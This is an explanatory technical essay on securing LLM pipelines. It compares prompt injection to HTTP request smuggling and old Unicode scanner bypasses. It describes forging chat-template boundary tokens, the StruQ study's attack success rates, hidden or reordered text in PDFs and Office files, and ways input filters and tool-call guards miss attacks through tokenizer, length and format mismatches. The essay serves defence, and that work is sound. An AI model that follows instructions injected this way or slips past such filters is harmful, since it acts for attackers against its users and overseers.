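Programmers still get this wrong. *Post Mortem* (2026), from the makers of the Crystal programming language, describes HTTP code that checked for `Content-Length` first and, if it found one, never examined `Transfer-Encoding`, which reverses the standard's order. A September 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a mistake in code that sends requests. HTTPX2, a library for making web requests, could add a `Content-Length` header to a request that already had a `Transfer-Encoding`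 header, so an ordinary program could produce an ambiguous request by accident.

### Repairing a request or rejecting it

A front server that receives an ambiguous request can rewrite it into a clear one or refuse it. In 2019, Kettle recommended that front servers rewrite, because refusal is more likely to affect legitimate visitors. A back server has to refuse the request and drop the connection, because it reads the request last, after the front server has already decided the length.

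Klein objects that rewriting a request protects only the servers behind the proxy that rewrites it. Suppose requests pass through two proxies before reaching a web server. The first proxy uses the first length, while the second uses the last length and forwards only that one. The web server then uses the same length as the second proxy, but the first proxy has used a different one, so an attacker can still smuggle a request between the two proxies. Nordstrom had made the same point in 2005, writing that the patches protected Squid and the servers behind it but that caches in front of it might still be at risk.

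Both recommendations are sound when applied at the right server. Rewriting requests works at the first server that mixes requests from different users, because nothing in front of it can lose track of where one request ends and the next begins on a shared connection. Every later server has to be strict about what it accepts, even if it also cleans up what it sends.

Klein's own defense checks only the parts of a request that determine its length, method and protocol version. It accepts only forms that the standard allows and ends the connection at the first violation. It blocked all the known attacks he tried. A list of permitted forms has the same advantage here as it had for file paths.

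### The robustness principle

Many servers tried to make sense of malformed requests because their programmers were following established advice. In 1981 Jon Postel, an editor of the internet's early standards, told programmers to "be conservative in what you do" and "liberal in what you accept from others". Allman explains in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* that this advice, known as the robustness principle, was meant to let independently written programs work together, particularly where a specification was ambiguous or incomplete. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) note in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that generations of programmers learned the principle from the software it had shaped.

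The advice helped a young network grow, but tolerance causes problems that build up over time. A draft standard quoted in push.cx's *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim* describes the cycle. One program makes an error, and others accept it, so nobody notices. More programs come to depend on the error, until every new program has to tolerate it too. The progress-bar estimate in HTTP followed this course. Postel may not have wanted the principle used this way. The same page quotes someone who knew him and recalled that he was unhappy that people cited it to excuse software that broke the rules.

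There is also a security objection that doesn't depend on errors spreading. A specification usually gives a valid message one correct reading, but it can't settle how to repair an invalid one. Two liberal receivers may repair the same message differently, as when one used the first length and the other used the last.

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an informational document from the Internet Architecture Board, proposes instead that maintainers keep revising a protocol's specification and software to remove ambiguities before they become permanent. This requires active maintainers, which many old protocols and products lack.

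Strictness can also block legitimate traffic. Kettle reported to AWS that its load balancer passed certain malformed headers on to servers that interpreted them differently. AWS already knew, but had decided not to change the default because some very old clients send such headers. Customers who want protection have to change two settings themselves. The project behind the firewall rules that Klein studied also warns users that its strictest levels block some legitimate requests.

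Sometimes nobody accepts responsibility for the disagreement. Klein reported that nginx ignores a Content-Length value with a space between its digits, while another server might read only the digits before the space or only those after it. The nginx developers replied that any server accepting such a header was at fault and should be fixed. They were right about the standard, but an attacker could still exploit the disagreement if a request passed through one server of each kind.

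A team that builds an LLM pipeline has a stronger case for rejection than AWS does, because it usually controls the software on both sides of its internal interfaces and has no twenty-year-old clients to support. It can be strict about the fields that determine where a message ends and who sent it, while remaining liberal about what people write inside the message.

### How a chat template marks boundaries

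An application that uses a chat model keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. The model takes one sequence of tokens, so the chat template turns the list into that sequence and marks each message's role, start and end.

The arrangement resembles a shared connection because text from people with different levels of authority travels in one stream, and the reader depends on markers in the stream to tell whose text is whose. If a retrieved document could produce a marker, the model might read the rest of the document as a message from the user or the developer. Many older systems had the same weakness. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes how the telephone network signaled the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. Callers could imitate the tone with a toy whistle of the right pitch and make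 free calls. Telephone companies ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

Chat templates can get a similar separation from special tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary assigns numbers to pieces of text, and it can reserve other numbers for special tokens that mark boundaries. Ordinary text should never produce a reserved number. But special tokens usually also have a written spelling so that programmers can put them in a template, and a document can contain the same spelling. Whether the spelling in the document becomes a special token depends on when the application runs the tokenizer.

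Suppose the number 900 means "a user's message begins here", and that the marker's spelling would take three ordinary tokens, 41, 87 and 12.

| Order of steps | Marker written by the template | Same spelling inside a document |
|---|---|---|
| Join everything as text, then tokenize | 900 | 900 |
| Tokenize each message as ordinary text, then add the markers | 900 | 41, 87, 12 |

In the first row, the tokenizer receives one long string with no record of who wrote which part, so text in the document creates a forged boundary. This can't happen in the second row, because only the template can produce the number 900. The model can still read and discuss the same characters in the document, but they don't mark a boundary.

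This is why text that spells a marker has to be encoded as ordinary text. Deleting the spelling also prevents the forgery, but it damages legitimate documents, such as a manual about chat templates. Deletion also works only if it catches every spelling that the tokenizer would convert and runs after any step that changes the text.

A team that runs its own model can apply the rule as follows:

1. Keep the messages as a list, with their roles, until the last possible step.
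2. Tokenize the content of each message with the recognition of special tokens turned off.
3. Insert the boundary tokens by number.
4. Count the boundary tokens in the result, and refuse the whole input if the count differs from what the template should have added.

The second step needs a check because tokenizer libraries have different defaults. One may convert marker spellings wherever they occur, while another may report an error. The fourth step corresponds to closing the connection in HTTP. If the count is wrong, the application can no longer determine where the messages begin, so choosing a stray token to delete would be a guess.

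Companies that offer models online usually accept a list of messages and apply the template themselves. The application therefore doesn't write the markers, much as HTTP/2 doesn't rely on headers to calculate message lengths. This helps only if the application keeps text from different sources separate. If a developer pastes a retrieved note into the user's message, the boundaries will be correct, but the note will still have the user's role. The same thing happened between CaMeL agents when one put outside text into its request to another.

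Some applications also add a second set of boundaries inside a message, for example by pasting in a transcript with a heading before each speaker's words. These headings are ordinary text, so anyone whose words appear in the transcript can include a fake one. A structured format with proper escaping, such as JSON, lets ordinary code determine where each entry ends, but whether the model follows those boundaries depends on its training.

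### StruQ

Chen and colleagues tested how well exact boundaries and training work together. They presented their two-part system, StruQ, at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025. It accepts a prompt from the developer and data from elsewhere as separate inputs.

The front end is ordinary code that joins the prompt and the data with five reserved tokens, which replace the plain-text headings of an earlier format called Alpaca. Before joining them, it deletes the spellings of these tokens from the data, repeating until nothing changes, because removing one string can create another. For example, deleting "cat" once from "ccatat" leaves "cat". The front end also deletes pairs of hash signs, which had let some forged headings through in testing, so a Markdown document would lose some of its heading marks.

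The second part is a model trained to follow only the prompt. Chen and colleagues started with a standard set of training examples, each with an instruction and the right answer and many with some data to work on. They changed the examples that had data as follows:

- About half stayed as they were, so that the model remained useful.
- About a quarter had an instruction from another example added at the end of the data.
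- About a quarter had a false answer added to the data, followed by another instruction, with made-up headings to suggest that a new exchange had begun.

The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction. The added instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model could not identify them by style and had to learn to use their position.

The tests used two small, publicly available models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and 208 tasks with data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in making the model print a particular phrase.

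| Attack | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary training | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An added instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| An instruction to ignore earlier ones | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| A forged exchange with unrelated headings | 29% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| A forged exchange with the real headings | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
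| Text refined with access to the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Forging message boundaries was by far the most effective of the simple attacks. An extra instruction alone seldom worked on the ordinary Llama model, but it nearly always worked when it seemed to belong to a new exchange. StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, with little effect on output quality. In an automated comparison with a reference model, the Llama version's win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6%, and the Mistral version's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

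Prompt-based defenses did much worse. When the forged exchange used the real headings, a warning in the prompt lowered the attack's success rate against Llama only from 96% to 83%, and quotation marks around the data lowered it to 85%. Repeating the original task after the data worked better, but the rate was still 39%. Another trained defense, BIPIA, used special markers but had no front end to remove them from the data. On the same test tasks, 23% of forged exchanges succeeded against it.

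### Nearly correct boundaries

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own system, StruQ, with headings that were almost right, such as ones with a different number of hash signs, a capital letter or a typo. The front end let most of these through. Against the ordinary Llama model, such changes made little difference, and the attacks succeeded 85–92% of the time. Attacks that replaced the key word in each heading with one of similar meaning still succeeded 61% of the time. Against StruQ, no variant succeeded more than 1% of the time.

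The ordinary model behaved like an extremely liberal receiver in Postel's sense. A conventional parser either recognizes a heading or doesn't, while the model responded to anything that resembled one. Exact tokenization can't prevent this, because an approximate heading was never a special token. Training keeps imitations of the markers from working, but Chen and colleagues say the real markers would still work against the trained model, so the front end's filter is also needed.

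The kind of training also matters. In a separate experiment without the front end, Chen and colleagues taught a model to refuse any request with incorrect headings, which is close to what a strict parser does. The best of six handwritten attacks then succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% after ordinary training, and the model also refused some legitimate requests. Strictness about format did not teach the model which instructions to follow. Training on both added instructions and forged exchanges reduced the best attack's success rate to 0%.

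The reserved tokens themselves added little security. Versions that kept some or all of the old plain-text headings were about as secure, as long as they had the filter and the training, and the strongest forged exchange succeeded against them 1% of the time. The version with reserved tokens throughout gave the best answers. The advantage of reserved tokens for designers is that they don't have to guess which ordinary characters to ban.

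### Instructions inside correctly marked data

The last two rows of the StruQ table show the limit of the comparison with HTTP. In those attacks, the front end had removed every real marker from the data, so the boundaries were exact, but the model still followed instructions in the data.

If two web servers both parse a request body as six bytes long, neither will treat the sixth byte as the start of a new request, whatever it contains. A model is a parser only in a loose sense and has no such fixed rule. The boundary tokens influence its output along with all the other tokens, and carefully chosen text can outweigh them.

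These attacks took more effort than the others. Refining a text with another language model took about 100 attempts per task. The method that used the model's internals took about 256,000, and it can't be used when the model's weights are secret. But the refinement method needs no special access, and it succeeded against StruQ's Mistral model more than a third of the time. In 68% of its attempts, the refined text was closely related to the developer's instruction. If the task was to run some code in the data, for instance, the attack was a line of code. A correct boundary helps little in such cases, because the developer has asked the model to act on what the data contains. The changed payment file in Garby and colleagues' tests caused the same difficulty.

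Several months after the first version of StruQ, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI extended the approach to more roles with the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank system messages above user messages and both above tool output. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalization of StruQ and report that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. StruQ's models are very small by current standards. GPT-5.5's results in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests suggest that training has since made models much better at respecting a boundary, but it still doesn't guarantee that they will.

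Chen and colleagues suggest that a different architecture might do better, perhaps one that stops the prompt and the data from influencing each other in the model's early layers. They also point out that StruQ suits programs more than conversations, because people chatting with a model are unlikely to label which of their words are instructions and which are data.

A team should therefore set separate standards for the two kinds of failure. It can require that no document ever produces a boundary token, and treat any exception as a bug in the template or tokenizer. For instructions inside correctly marked data, it can only measure how often the model follows them, so the model also needs external limits such as CaMeL's.

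## Matching retrieved text to what people see

A chat template can mark which words came from a document, but those words may differ from the ones a person sees on opening it. Companies often let an assistant read files that someone has reviewed and approved. If the loader gives the model text that differs from what the reviewer saw, the model works from text the reviewer didn't approve.

### From the page to the prompt

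Suppose a staff handbook stored as a PDF contains the sentence "Send your résumé by Friday." By the time an assistant answers a question about the handbook, the sentence exists in four versions.

| Version | Who or what reads it | How it can differ from the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed page | A person | |
| Extracted text | Everything later in the pipeline | Words missing, added or in another order; accents stored as separate code points |
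| Search form | The search index or embedding model | Capitals and accents removed; text cut into passages |
| Retrieved passage | The language model | Capitals and accents back; surrounding text missing |

Extraction leaves the most room for differences between the retrieved text and what people see. A PDF contains instructions for drawing shapes, and separate tables in the file map those shapes to characters. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that this separation is deliberate, because it supports searching and accessibility, but that the PDF standard does not require the shapes and characters to agree.

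The standard also does not require a file to store words in reading order. Liu and Ming describe a two-column page of six words that a person reads across the rows as A B C D E F. The file stores the left column first, so a loader that follows the file's order returns A C E B D F. This may separate a label in the left column from its value in the right column, even though no word is hidden or wrong.

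In office files, stored values can also differ from displayed ones. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays $1,000, because the cell's format shows figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet loaders Li tested returned the stored number. On a test slide with four text boxes, four of five PowerPoint loaders returned the boxes in an order no reader would use.

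Loaders also return text that the normal view leaves out, such as speaker notes and hidden rows, and omit some text that is visible there. Li gives the example of a manual with a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in its footer. If the loader reads only the body, every sentence of the model's summary can be correct, but the limit will still be missing.

### How often loaders depart from the page

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these differences. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested loaders for retrieval systems. Liu and Ming covered PDFs. Li covered Office files, as did *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

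| Study | Formats | Loaders or tools | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castagnaro and colleagues | Word, HTML, PDF | 5 | 357 scenarios | 74.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Liu and Ming | PDF | 16 | 25 kinds of difference | Tools returned the differing text in 251 of 400 pairings of tool and case (63%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Word, Excel, PowerPoint | 13 | 21 kinds of difference | 14 kinds affected 67–100% of the tools that read the format; 7 affected 11–33% |
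| Li | Word, Excel, PowerPoint | 10 | 31 places in a file that hold text | 19 gave at least one tool text that people can't see; at least one tool dropped visible text from the other 12 |

The percentages aren't comparable. The 74.4% is a success rate for attacks, which is not quite the share of files whose text differed. The other three studies include only cases that at least one tool got wrong, so their results measure how common known problems are among loaders, not how often an ordinary file causes trouble.

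Li's count of 2,229 real Office files comes closer to that. Of the Word documents, 7% contained hidden text and 56% had footers. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of the presentations, and 7% of the spreadsheets had a format that materially changed a displayed value. Almost all of this is presumably innocent, but it means that even without an attacker, a retrieval system will index text its users have never seen and miss text they have seen. *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which tested search methods on a 780-page financial report, likewise found that damage from PDF conversion limited every method.

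A capable model can't recover text it never received. Li gave three current models only the extracted text of four misleading documents, and all three gave the misleading answer in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the budget total against the individual items, but the loader had returned those unscaled too, so they added up to the total.

The loader therefore matters more than the model. Liu and Ming found that three Anthropic models of different strengths were exposed to the same 15 of 25 PDF problems. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's service and 17 through Microsoft's. In Li's tests, misleading Office files fooled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials. They fooled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 24%, because it unpacked the files and inspected their parts.

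A team may not know which loader it uses, since frameworks choose one by default. Liu and colleagues surveyed sixteen popular open-source LLM projects and found that their defaults relied on a small group of affected loaders. Harmless test files can identify the loader. Liu and Ming distinguished seven loaders available in LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, with only two PDFs. An auditor can keep such files and repeat the test after each update.

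### Accents, capitals and the search index

Invisible characters caused problems for search engines before anyone connected search engines to language models. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) reported that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same words with 250 invisible characters added returned none. The paper distinguished this effect on searching from an effect on indexing, in which unusual characters in a document keep ordinary queries from finding it.

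Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, measured both with altered copies of a simplified English Wikipedia. Ordinary queries in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, missed about 99% of the altered articles for each of seven kinds of change. Google found nearly all the indexed pages with added joiners or non-joiners but none with lookalike letters, so it seems to have removed some unusual characters and kept others.

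Normalization can make text harder to find if a search engine applies it differently to queries and to the index. In Elasticsearch, articles with zero-width spaces in their titles were almost impossible to find, even when the query contained the same spaces. Boucher and colleagues infer that the engine ignored these characters in queries. It evidently did not ignore them in the same way when it built the index, so searches usually failed with or without the spaces.

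Many retrievers now use an embedding model, either alone or alongside an exact-match index. The model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar vectors. The retriever uses the same model to turn the query into a vector, then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it.

An embedding model has its own tokenizer, which may change the text before splitting it into tokens. Many embedding models descend from BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The tokenizer for BERT's "uncased" version lower-cases the text, separates accents from letters as NFD does, and deletes the accents. It also deletes joiners and other invisible format characters. The "cased" version keeps capitals and accents. The retriever uses the resulting vector only to choose a passage, and normally sends the language model the stored text with its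 accents and capitals intact.

For example, a user searches a collection of three passages for "résumé", typing each é as a single code point. The second passage has the same sentence as the first, but it came from a PDF that stores each accent separately from its letter.

| Component | What it reads in the query | "Send your résumé by Friday", é as one code point | The same sentence, é as two code points | "Work will resume on Friday" |
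|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match index without normalization | résumé, 8 bytes | Match | No match, because the word has 10 bytes | No match |
| Accent-stripping embedding model | resume | Some similarity score | Exactly the same score | Probably a lower score, though it contains the query's only word |
| Language model | résumé | A request for a CV | A request for a CV, in different tokens | A statement about restarting work |

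Here the index matches text too strictly and the embedding model matches it too loosely. The language model can probably identify the third passage as irrelevant if the retriever returns it, but it can't detect that the second is missing if the index fails to match it. Converting both documents and queries to NFC lets the index match the second passage.

Accent stripping is less clearly a fault, because it helps people who type "resume" when they mean "résumé". It does more harm in languages where accents distinguish common words. In French, *pêche* (fishing) and *péché* (sin) both become "peche", so the embedding model can tell them apart only from the surrounding words.

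### Keeping one shared text

The index and the embedding model can each simplify text in their own way, as long as neither passes its simplified copy on. A team can arrange this as follows:

1. Keep the original file unchanged, with a record of the loader and its version.
2. Extract the text once and convert it to NFC. This is the shared text.
3. Build every index from the shared text, and prepare each query the way that index prepared its documents.
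4. Record where each passage starts and ends in the shared text, and which page and part of the page it came from.
5. When a passage matches, copy it from the shared text by position and give that copy to the model.
6. Take quotations in the answer from the same copy, and have ordinary code check that they match.

Normalization changes the length of some strings. If each é in résumé is written as two code points, normalization shortens the word from eight code points to six, and everything after it moves two positions earlier. The loader's record of where a later word appeared on the page will then point to the wrong place unless the software adjusts it.

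*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on retrieval systems, uses much of this arrangement. Its keyword index and embedding model process the same passages, and one setting restricts answers to quoted passages with citations. It normalizes text with NFKC, which is reasonable for testing attacks but would alter formulas in a real collection.

A pipeline should label text that the page doesn't display rather than automatically delete it. A sales team may want to search its speaker notes, and an image's alternative text may be the only description of a chart. With the label, the retriever can leave such text out by default, or the assistant can tell the user that a figure came from the notes and not the slide.

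### Comparing the text with the rendered page

A shared text keeps the later components consistent, but if the loader misread the page, they all inherit the error. To detect this, software can render the page as an image, run optical character recognition (OCR) on it, and compare the result with the extracted text. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026) describes how this comparison exposed a falsified medical certificate whose extracted text named one doctor while the rendered page showed another.

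In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues had proposed replacing the input with the OCR text. In tests on a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. It also lowered the model's score on ordinary sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR software misread some of them. Using OCR only for comparison avoids that damage, because a misread word causes a false alarm but leaves the indexed text unchanged.

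*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reduced the false alarms by comparing less text. The tool looks for passages that resemble instructions to a model, such as a request for a positive review, and runs OCR only on those parts of the page. The table compares it with three other checks, two of which mostly avoid rendering.

| Check | False alarms | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint, on PDF and HTML | About 0.09% | OCR on suspicious passages only |
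| Full rendering and OCR of PDFs, timed by Liu and Ming | Not reported | Over 20 seconds |
| Liu and Ming's scan of a PDF's structure | Up to 6.8% of academic papers for one family of problems | Under 0.3 seconds |
| Li's comparison using the rules of Office formats | 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%) | About 0.5 milliseconds, or 12 seconds if it has to render |

PhantomLint achieves its very low rate on a narrow task. It would let the budget total through, because a number doesn't resemble an instruction. It also searches only for extracted words that are missing from the image, so it can't detect a dropped footer or a changed order. In Li's figure, by contrast, several of the five alarms were real differences in harmless files, such as text placed outside the visible slide. Such alarms are useful if the aim is to match the page, but they don't show whether anyone meant harm.

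Comparing 100,000 PDFs at 20 seconds each would take one machine 23 days. That is tolerable for a collection that changes slowly, because each document needs the comparison only once, before it enters the index. A faster approach, which Li's system uses, is to apply the format's own rules first and render only the documents those rules leave ambiguous. Li estimates that about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents, and 99% of presentations would need rendering. The figure for presentations is so high because the file format specifies the positions of text boxes but not their reading order.

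The rendered image is also an imperfect reference. Li's system compares two rendering programs, which disagreed on one of 26 slide layouts. One of them also misread the number format in the budget spreadsheet. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that a detector using only OCR can miss content inside the file, and one using only the file's text can miss content that appears only in the image.

Some systems give the model images of the pages. *PIXELRAG* (2026) argues for searching screenshots of web pages instead of extracted text, because layout helps locate the answer. Using images can also protect against misleading files. When Li tested the document application Notion with several models, the one that resisted every attack had also examined the rendered document.

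But images cost more, and services may stop using them without notice. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 PDF problems in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages it was exposed to 21 of them, apparently because it had switched to text extraction. Reading from images alone also loses accuracy. In *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), adding OCR text to images of the right pages raised models' share of correct answers by 13 to 16 percentage points. The extra text helped with written evidence but not with charts. So for most document collections, it makes sense to keep the extracted text and check it against the image.

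### Where exact matching ends

The older lesson about canonical forms applies fully to the shared text. Ordinary code can confirm that a passage in the prompt matches the recorded part of the shared text byte for byte, and that every index came from the same version of that text. A team can treat a failure of either check as a bug, as it would a stray boundary token.

One canonical form can stand for a whole group of strings because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Similarity matches don't have this property. Retrievers usually measure the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose a team treats any score above 0.8 as a match, and three passages have vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The middle passage matches both of the others, with a score of 0.87, but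 they score only 0.5 with each other.

Many retrievers return a set number of the closest passages, such as ten, instead of using a fixed threshold. A new document can therefore push a passage out of the results even though neither the passage nor the query has changed. As with the language model, a team can only measure how often the retriever works as intended, using test queries that include the same words with and without accents.

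Similarity search is therefore suitable for finding candidate documents, but not for identifying a specific one. If a user asks the assistant to delete the old café menu, the retriever may return a file, but the tool should receive the exact identifier stored with that file's passages, not a name the model has retyped.

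## Giving a filter the same text as the component behind it

Many systems run an input filter on a retrieved passage before the model reads it. Even when the passage matches the page exactly, the filter can miss something if it processes the text differently from the model. Makers of network security products had to fix a similar mismatch in 2007.

### Full-width letters in 2007

Unicode has a second set of Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks, drawn as wide as a Chinese character so that they line up in East Asian text. In these full-width letters, "menu" is written "ｍｅｎｕ". NFKC converts them to ordinary ASCII (Unicodebook, *Unicode issues*).

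Ozavci (2007), in *GS07-01 Full-Width and Half-Width Unicode Encoding IDS/IPS/WAF Bypass Vulnerability*, reported that Microsoft's web server and .NET Framework decoded full-width and half-width characters in web requests, while most products that scanned the requests for attacks did not. CERT/CC's *HTTP content scanning systems full-width/half-width Unicode encoding bypass* (2007, VU#739224) lists eight vendors with affected products, including Cisco and McAfee, and dozens more whose status is unknown. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Full-Width/Half-Width Unicode Bypasses HTTP Scanning* explained that the encoding was harmless by itself but let attacks that a scanner would normally detect pass unnoticed.

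Suppose a scanner searches requests for the word "menu" in ordinary letters.

| Word in the request | Scanner's result | Server that converts full-width letters | Server that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| menu | Match | Uses "menu" | Uses "menu" |
| ｍｅｎｕ | No match | Uses "menu" | Uses "ｍｅｎｕ" |

In the second row, the scanner is wrong about one server and right about the other. Its designer can't choose the correct behavior without knowing which server will receive the request, just as the intrusion monitors of 1998 needed information about each host's operating system. So a filter must check text in the form its target will use.

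Vendors repaired their scanners either by improving how they normalized requests before scanning or by flagging the unusual encoding. IBM changed its normalization code, and Stonesoft stated that version 4.0 of its product already normalized requests well enough. Secure Computing's Sidewinder blocked or logged requests that used the encoding, although a bug made it possible to evade this check until July 2007. Juniper's *HTTP* describes a similar check. Flagging the encoding works even if nobody knows how the server handles it, but it also flags legitimate uses of full-width letters.

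An auditor also has to check which version of a scanner is installed. CERT/CC lists the open-source scanner Snort as unaffected, but Secure Computing reported that its SnapGear products were vulnerable because they included a vulnerable version of Snort.

### Comparing an input filter with its model

In an LLM pipeline, the input filter is often a classifier, a small model trained to label text as harmless or malicious. One example is Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in two sizes. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a repost of Meta's documentation, both are built on Microsoft's DeBERTa models and use a modified tokenizer. The language model behind the filter normally has a different tokenizer, so the two receive different tokens even if the application gives them the same string. This can affect security, since *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics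 and Behavior* (2026) reports that safety training can fail to carry over when the same bytes are split into different tokens.

Normalization can also depend on the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The configuration file for Qwen models specifies NFC. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) found that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM follow this setting, while llama.cpp and ollama ignore it. With vLLM, a Qwen model receives the 9-byte spelling of café.txt whichever spelling the user sends, but with ollama it receives the spelling as sent. If a team tests a filter with one engine and deploys another, the test results may not apply to the deployed system.

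Length limits cause a larger mismatch. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them all. Scanning more segments produces more false alarms per document. At a setting that flagged 1% of harmless English prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's test and the smaller one 88.7%. A document of 100,000 tokens has 196 segments. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the filter would flag 86% of harmless documents of that length. The real figure may be lower because errors within a document probably aren't independent. A team should measure false alarms per document as well as per segment.

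Other filters stop at a limit. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Model Armor screens up to 65,536 tokens for prompt injection, skips files larger than 4 MB, and scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. If the text is too long and the filter finds nothing, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` instead of `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. An application that blocks text only when the filter reports a match would let this text through, much as Envoy's pattern matcher did with malformed headers. In July 2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* gave a lower limit of 10,000 tokens for the prompt injection filter and called the skipped result `SKIP_DETECTION`, so code written at that time needs checking.

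The filter's position matters too. Microsoft (2025) describes Spotlighting, a technique that changes outside text so that a model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. One version puts a mark between the words, and another encodes the whole text in base64, a standard way of writing bytes as letters and digits. The model can decode base64, but a classifier placed after this step might receive only the encoded characters, so it should run before the encoding. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends treating any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until a component has classified it again, which would also cover text that a tool decodes later.

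A team can compare a filter and a model with a few harmless strings:

| Setting | What to compare | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode form | Both tokenizers' configuration files, and whether each engine follows them | Tokenize both spellings of café and see whether the tokens match |
| Capitals, accents and invisible characters | Whether either tokenizer removes them | Tokenize "Résumé", "resume" and a Persian word with a non-joiner |
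| Length | Each component's limit, counted with its own tokenizer | Send plain text just over the limit and read the result |
| Segments | Where the filter cuts long text | Print the segments and check that they overlap and cover everything |
| Position | Any step between the filter and the model that changes text | Save what each component receives and compare the bytes |

Matching these settings gives the classifier and the model the same characters, but they may still interpret a sentence differently. Microsoft calls its classifier a probabilistic defense, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but may not detect every instance. Wherever the design allows, Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

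### How the form of a tool call affects a guard

Guards that judge tool calls face a similar problem. Developers usually train and test them on JSON calls with a tool name and named arguments. Many coding agents instead act through one or two general tools that run Python code or shell commands, so the guard receives the real action as a string inside an argument. *TOOLROSETTA* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested whether this difference in format changes the guard's decision.

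They took steps from existing safety benchmarks and rewrote only the proposed action, leaving the user's request, the history and the safe or unsafe label unchanged. A request to rename a file would look like this in their four forms:

| Form | Action |
|---|---|
| JSON | `rename_file {"old": "café.txt", "new": "menu.txt"}` |
| Python | `rename_file(old='café.txt', new='menu.txt')` |
| Shell | `rename_file --old 'café.txt' --new menu.txt` |
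| Prose | I will now rename the file café.txt to menu.txt. |

A language model wrote the prose sentences, and ordinary code produced the Python and shell versions. The code parsed each version and accepted it only if the tool and arguments exactly matched the original. All 6,764 steps with suitable arguments passed this check, so a change in the action could not have caused a change in the decision.

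It could still come from chance or from the longer list of tools that the Python and shell forms require. Two placebo versions measured these effects. One added a space after the action, and the other added a tool definition but left the action unchanged. The second placebo proved necessary because the extra definition alone led Llama 4 Maverick to catch 3.7 percentage points more of the unsafe AgentDojo actions.

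The main tests used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo and 718 from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests. The table gives the share of harmless AgentDojo actions that each guard blocked when they were written as JSON, and the change in percentage points when the same actions were written as code. The results cover eleven guards, counting a version of Gemini that could not see the user's request.

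| Guard | Blocked in JSON | Change in Python | Change in shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Specialized guards* | | | |
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| *General-purpose models* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
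| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with or without the request | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Four of the five specialized guards blocked far more harmless actions in the shell form. Their false-positive rates also rose on AgentHarm, by 11 to 17 points. The two frontier models, Claude and Gemini, barely changed on either benchmark; the largest shift was a 3.4-point rise for Gemini on AgentHarm. Nemotron's false-positive rate on AgentHarm fell by 5.8 points, but it caught about as many unsafe actions as before.

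TS-Guard also caught 6.6 points more of the unsafe AgentDojo actions in the shell form, but its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on safe and unsafe actions, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. This suggests that it did not simply become more cautious. On ASB, TS-Guard's home benchmark, its false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points.

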